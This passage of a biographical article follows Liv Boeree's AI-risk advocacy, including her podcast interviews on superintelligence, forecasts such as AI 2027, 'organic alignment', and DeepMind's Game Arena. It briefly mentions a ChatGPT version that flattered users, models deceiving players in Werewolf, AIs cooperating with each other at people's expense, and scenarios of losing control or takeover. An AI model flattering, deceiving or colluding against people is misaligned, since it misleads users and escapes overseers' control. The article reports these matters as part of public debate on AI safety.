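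But she didn't want a central authority deciding who may read what, which she called "an awful outcome". Alexander had described the same choice in 2014. A single ruler can end destructive competition, but may turn out to be someone like Stalin. Boeree wanted a path between tyranny and what she called "self-terminating chaos", but told Topol she didn't know where it was.

### What became of the pledges

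The TED talk welcomed two recent promises as steps in the right direction. Boeree warned at the time that they were still mostly words.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured up to that date, to be spent over four years. This was less than a fifth of all OpenAI's future computing power, though people often described it as a full fifth. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had at times struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune the same month that, according to people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had never provided the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

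The second was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Anthropic sorted models into levels of danger, set out the safeguards each level required, and committed to pausing if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

A unilateral commitment to pause is a promise to be cautious whatever the rival does. In the first version of the example, a developer that keeps this promise always scores one point less than it would by rushing. Anthropic had made its promise when no treaty or law bound its competitors to do the same.

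## The Win-Win podcast and public advocacy, 2023–2026

Boeree ended her TED talk by asking AI companies to change how they compete. On her podcast, *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*, she mostly tries to find out how that could happen. The podcast grew out of her March 2023 conversation with Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, which studies how the public can make better sense of technology and catastrophic risks. They discussed how AI, long before it matches human abilities, could speed up the harm the economy already does. Boeree later numbered this conversation episode 0. Podcast apps date it to February 2025, almost two years after the video came out.

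The series' slogan is "Don't hate the players, change the game!" Boeree talks to guests about competition in their fields and how to turn contests with losers into win-wins, meaning outcomes or rules that leave every party better off. Most interviews last one to two and a half hours, and many end with a round of quick predictions. Kurganov sometimes co-hosts, and Boeree records some episodes in front of an audience.

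Boeree had released 56 episodes by March 2026, and she released another on 1 April. Over the previous year, she had released one about every three weeks. Her subjects have included the fall of Rome, nuclear power, falling birth rates and British politics. She recorded one episode on a boat off the Texas coast while a SpaceX rocket took off. AI has taken up more of the podcast recently. It was the main subject of eight of the 19 episodes from March 2025 to April 2026, and all five from 2026 were at least partly about it.

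### Back at the poker table

In December 2024, five years after she retired, Boeree played at WSOP Paradise, a World Series festival in the Bahamas. She finished fourth in its $25,000 Super Main Event and won $2.8 million, then the largest prize any woman had won in a poker tournament. Some speaker agencies date this result to 2020, but WSOP Paradise was first held in 2023. The prize makes up about 42 per cent of the roughly $6.7 million she had won in live tournaments by August 2025. One tournament involves too few hands to show whether her game had kept up with players who study solvers full time.

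She announced that she would give 20 per cent of the prize, or $560,000, to the fight against factory farming. That is ten times the minimum share REG used to ask of poker players and twice what Giving What We Can asks of its members.

Four months later she interviewed Lewis Bollard, who researches farm animal welfare. In the episode notes, Boeree linked to a campaign against the EATS Act, a bill in the US Congress. California's Proposition 12 bans shops in the state from selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm is. The EATS Act would stop states from imposing such rules on farmers elsewhere. Proposition 12 works like a compulsory filter in Alexander's fish-farming story. Farmers who pay for more space don't lose Californian customers to farmers who don't, because the latter can't sell their pork there.

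### Forecasts, bans and "organic alignment"

Several of Boeree's guests in 2025 shared her worry that laboratories may soon build something they can't control, but they had different ideas about what to do.

In the Win-Win episode *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), Boeree and Kurganov talked to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had left OpenAI the year before. He had risked losing his shares in the company by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it. The episode came out on the day he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The hosts asked him whether OpenAI's behaviour could be justified. They also graded his old forecasts. The best known is a 2021 essay, written more than a year before ChatGPT came out, about what AI would be like in 2026.

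Kokotajlo also runs war games about AI, in which players take roles such as the head of a laboratory or a government and decide what to do as the systems improve. Many of these games end with one person taking over the world. The organisers and players supply the assumptions, so the results can't show how likely that is. They are more useful for showing how a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable could lead to that outcome.

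The next month, Boeree interviewed Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, and Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI. They argued that nobody should build superintelligent AI, because even well-meaning developers could lose control of it and anyone who kept control would have far too much power. But Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could steer might bring abundance that is impossible without one. He declined to guess what motivates the heads of AI companies, but noted that many of them had written about these benefits long before they were billionaires.

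Boeree asked her guests why the market couldn't manage the risks and whether governments should regulate computing power. Training a leading model takes a lot of electricity and many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors would find it much easier to count chips than to judge whether a finished model is safe. Counting chips would also let each developer see more of what its rivals are doing.

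Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued on the podcast in September that controlling AI is the wrong goal. He thinks that attempts to fix an AI's values in advance will fail. His alternative, "organic alignment", is modeled on how cells form a body and people form a team. Each member comes to see itself as part of the group and to care about the others. Shear wants AI to care about people as family, and prefers a society of many different AIs to a single dominant one. His company, Softmax, studies how such groups form by putting small AI agents with simple goals into virtual worlds.

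In her introduction, Boeree wrote that the laboratories were "still a long way from proving it can be safely controlled", so she had reason to want an alternative. But she and Shear also discussed the serious difficulty that AI agents could align with each other without aligning with humans. A body's cells cooperate largely because they share the same genes and die together. People and AI systems share no such fate unless somebody arranges it, and a close-knit society of AIs might cooperate at people's expense.

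### Her own position in late 2025

Boeree set out her own views in *The Scouts*, an episode of the AI documentary podcast *The Last Invention* released on 13 November 2025. Its makers use "scouts" for people who think superintelligence could be very good for the world but want far more preparation for it. The other scout in the episode was William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism.

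Unlike Aguirre and Bourgon, Boeree hopes for a future that humans share with "whatever fun new species" emerge. She thinks people need more intelligence to solve problems like climate change, which they have failed to stop despite understanding its cause for decades. But she believes the world is on a "lose-lose path". In her account, environmental damage, failing institutions and declining mental health worsen one another and lead to conflict between countries with nuclear weapons, which at worst ends in extinction. She thinks there is a narrow path to a good outcome.

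The contest between the United States and China "terrifies" Boeree. If there were no other option, she would rather the United States won, because she values personal freedom and self-determination. But she doubts that anyone can win while everyone is cutting corners. MacAskill worries more about what happens if somebody does win. He thinks it quite likely that a single country would end up governing the whole world, and that an army of AIs and robots could be trained to obey one person.

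When the interviewer asked what the United States should do, Boeree said it should put much more effort into diplomacy. She complained that nobody seemed to be trying it with China, at least in public. This was only a slight exaggeration. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither step limited AI development.

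Her model is nuclear disarmament, which she dates to the years after the fall of the Berlin Wall. She stressed that each side reduced its weapons a little at a time and showed the other that it had done so. The history supports her argument more strongly than she suggested, because the two sides had started before the Wall fell. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, still rivals, agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to let each other's inspectors check. AI is harder to inspect, however, because a finished AI model is a set of files that somebody can copy, whereas a missile is large and takes time to replace.

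Boeree also defended the people who run the laboratories, a couple of whom she knows. She said they would like to spend longer on testing, but slower releases could lose them engineers who want their names on the latest and best products. Staff at some laboratories had told her they were embarrassed by releases that went wrong. She mentioned Google's image generator, which drew black Nazis, and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users to a shocking degree. She feared that similar mistakes would do much more damage once models were more persuasive and could act online without supervision.

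The point about engineers adds a reason why a company might suffer for being cautious even if its customers and investors were patient. But the evidence is what insiders have told a sympathetic acquaintance, and anyone who runs an AI company has an interest in blaming competitors for how fast the company moves. Boeree still held these leaders partly responsible, and thought those with the most power should face the most pressure, along with some sympathy.

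The interviewer asked whether her hopes made her an accelerationist, someone who supports developing technology as fast as possible. Boeree replied that it depends on what is accelerating. She considers most institutions "grossly outdated" and wants new ones to develop quickly, and she called herself a "wisdom accelerator". She thinks new technology now shapes institutions, which shape people's ideas. She wants to reverse the order, so that people first decide what future they want to leave their grandchildren, then build institutions around those ideas and let the institutions guide the technology.

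This describes her goal better than how to reach it. People rarely agree on a philosophy before they build an institution, and the treaties she admires came from governments that disagreed about almost everything else. Her proposal also depends on institutions developing faster than AI, the opposite of what Alexander expected in 2014.

### Tyler Cowen on institutions and markets

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, agrees with Boeree that institutions are a weak point. In a January 2026 episode, he told her and Kurganov that slow and inflexible institutions may be a bigger danger than a superintelligence that escapes control. He thinks the effects of AI depend more on how people adopt it than on how capable it is, and that people often exaggerate the threat of mass unemployment or the collapse of civilisation. Cowen sees slow institutions as a reason to expect slower change,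 while Boeree is more alarmed by them because she doubts that AI development will slow down to match.

The three also debated Cowen's view that people who discuss AI risk pay too little attention to markets. On this view, investors can make money by spotting trouble before others do, so if a disaster were likely, some should be betting on it and moving prices.

This argument is strongest for disasters that investors would survive. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so a trader could profit only if other people became frightened while there was still time to spend the money.

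Interest rates might be a better sign than share prices, because people who may not be alive next year have less reason to save. Suppose savers want a return of 2 per cent a year after inflation, and then come to believe there is a 1 per cent chance each year that everyone will die. To get the same average return, they would need a rate of 1.02/0.99 − 1, or about 3 per cent. An increase of one percentage point would be easy to see but hard to interpret, because rates might also rise if governments borrowed more, or if people expected AI to make them rich and saw less need to save.

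Another problem is that share prices reflect what a company's owners expect to receive, while in a Moloch trap much of the harm falls on other people. Investors could therefore value AI companies correctly even if Boeree is right about the race.

### The first paid partnership

On 6 February 2026 Boeree released an interview with John Schultz, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, about Game Arena. In this project, DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's data-science competition platform, test language models by having them play games. The models had played 900,000 hands of poker. They also played Werewolf, in which a few players have secret roles and must lie to survive while the rest try to identify them. Researchers can use the game to study how well a model deceives others and how well it spots deception.

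Poker tests need many hands because luck affects the results. Suppose the result of a hand typically varies by about ten big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets), and the better player wins an average of 0.05 big blinds per hand. Over n hands, luck typically moves the average by about 10/√n. After 1,000 hands that is 0.32 big blinds, six times the better player's advantage. After 900,000 hands it is 0.01, a fifth of the advantage. But if those 900,000 hands were split among ten models that all played each other, each of the 45 pairs would get 20,000 hands, and luck would still typically move the average by 0.07. That would be enough to separate a strong model from a very weak one, but not two that were nearly equal.

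Google paid for this episode, and Boeree told her audience that it was the first paid partnership on her channel. She wrote that the opinions were her own but that "there are also direct financial incentives behind this particular interview".

This matters because Google is one of the main competitors in the race she criticises. Disclosure lets viewers be more sceptical, but it doesn't remove the incentive. A commentator who hopes for more sponsorship might choose gentler subjects without saying anything she doesn't believe. Boeree makes a similar point about the heads of AI companies. The sponsored conversation did cover safety, as she and Schultz discussed whether it could be dangerous for language models to learn social games. A single declared payment is weak evidence of bias, but it is a good reason to check what she says about Google against other sources.

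### Ball and Kokotajlo

In the episode of 1 April 2026, Kokotajlo returned to debate Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI. Boeree asked them whether governments should regulate advanced AI or leave it to markets and technology executives. They began with a current example, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for another podcast, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years and takes seriously the danger of people using AI to develop biological weapons. But Ball thinks a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to what the public wants once a problem appears. Kokotajlo wants governments to act much earlier. He has since described to Lawfare a plan for how policymakers could delay superintelligence, called *AI 2040: Plan A*.

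Much of this disagreement depends on what the first serious failure would look like. A government that waited could learn from a bad but limited failure and write a better law, but people might not get a second chance if they lost control of a superintelligence. Boeree's precautionary principle puts her closer to Kokotajlo on this question, although she shares Ball's concern about concentrated power.

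She called the event an "anti-debate", a format that the producer Stephanie Lepp devised. Ball and Kokotajlo argued in the usual way for about 30 minutes. Then each had to give the strongest version of the other's case and look for weaknesses in his own. They also spent 26 minutes looking together for a position both could accept. The format gives each speaker a reason to understand his opponent, whereas an ordinary debate mainly rewards scoring points. It is a small example of what Boeree means by changing the game, though two guests cooperating for an hour and a half have much less at stake than two AI companies.

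Boeree didn't declare a winner. Two weeks later, in *Anti-Debate* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she asked readers which speaker they found more compelling and how she could improve the format. She also asked for ideas for future anti-debates, on AI or any other important, hotly contested subject.
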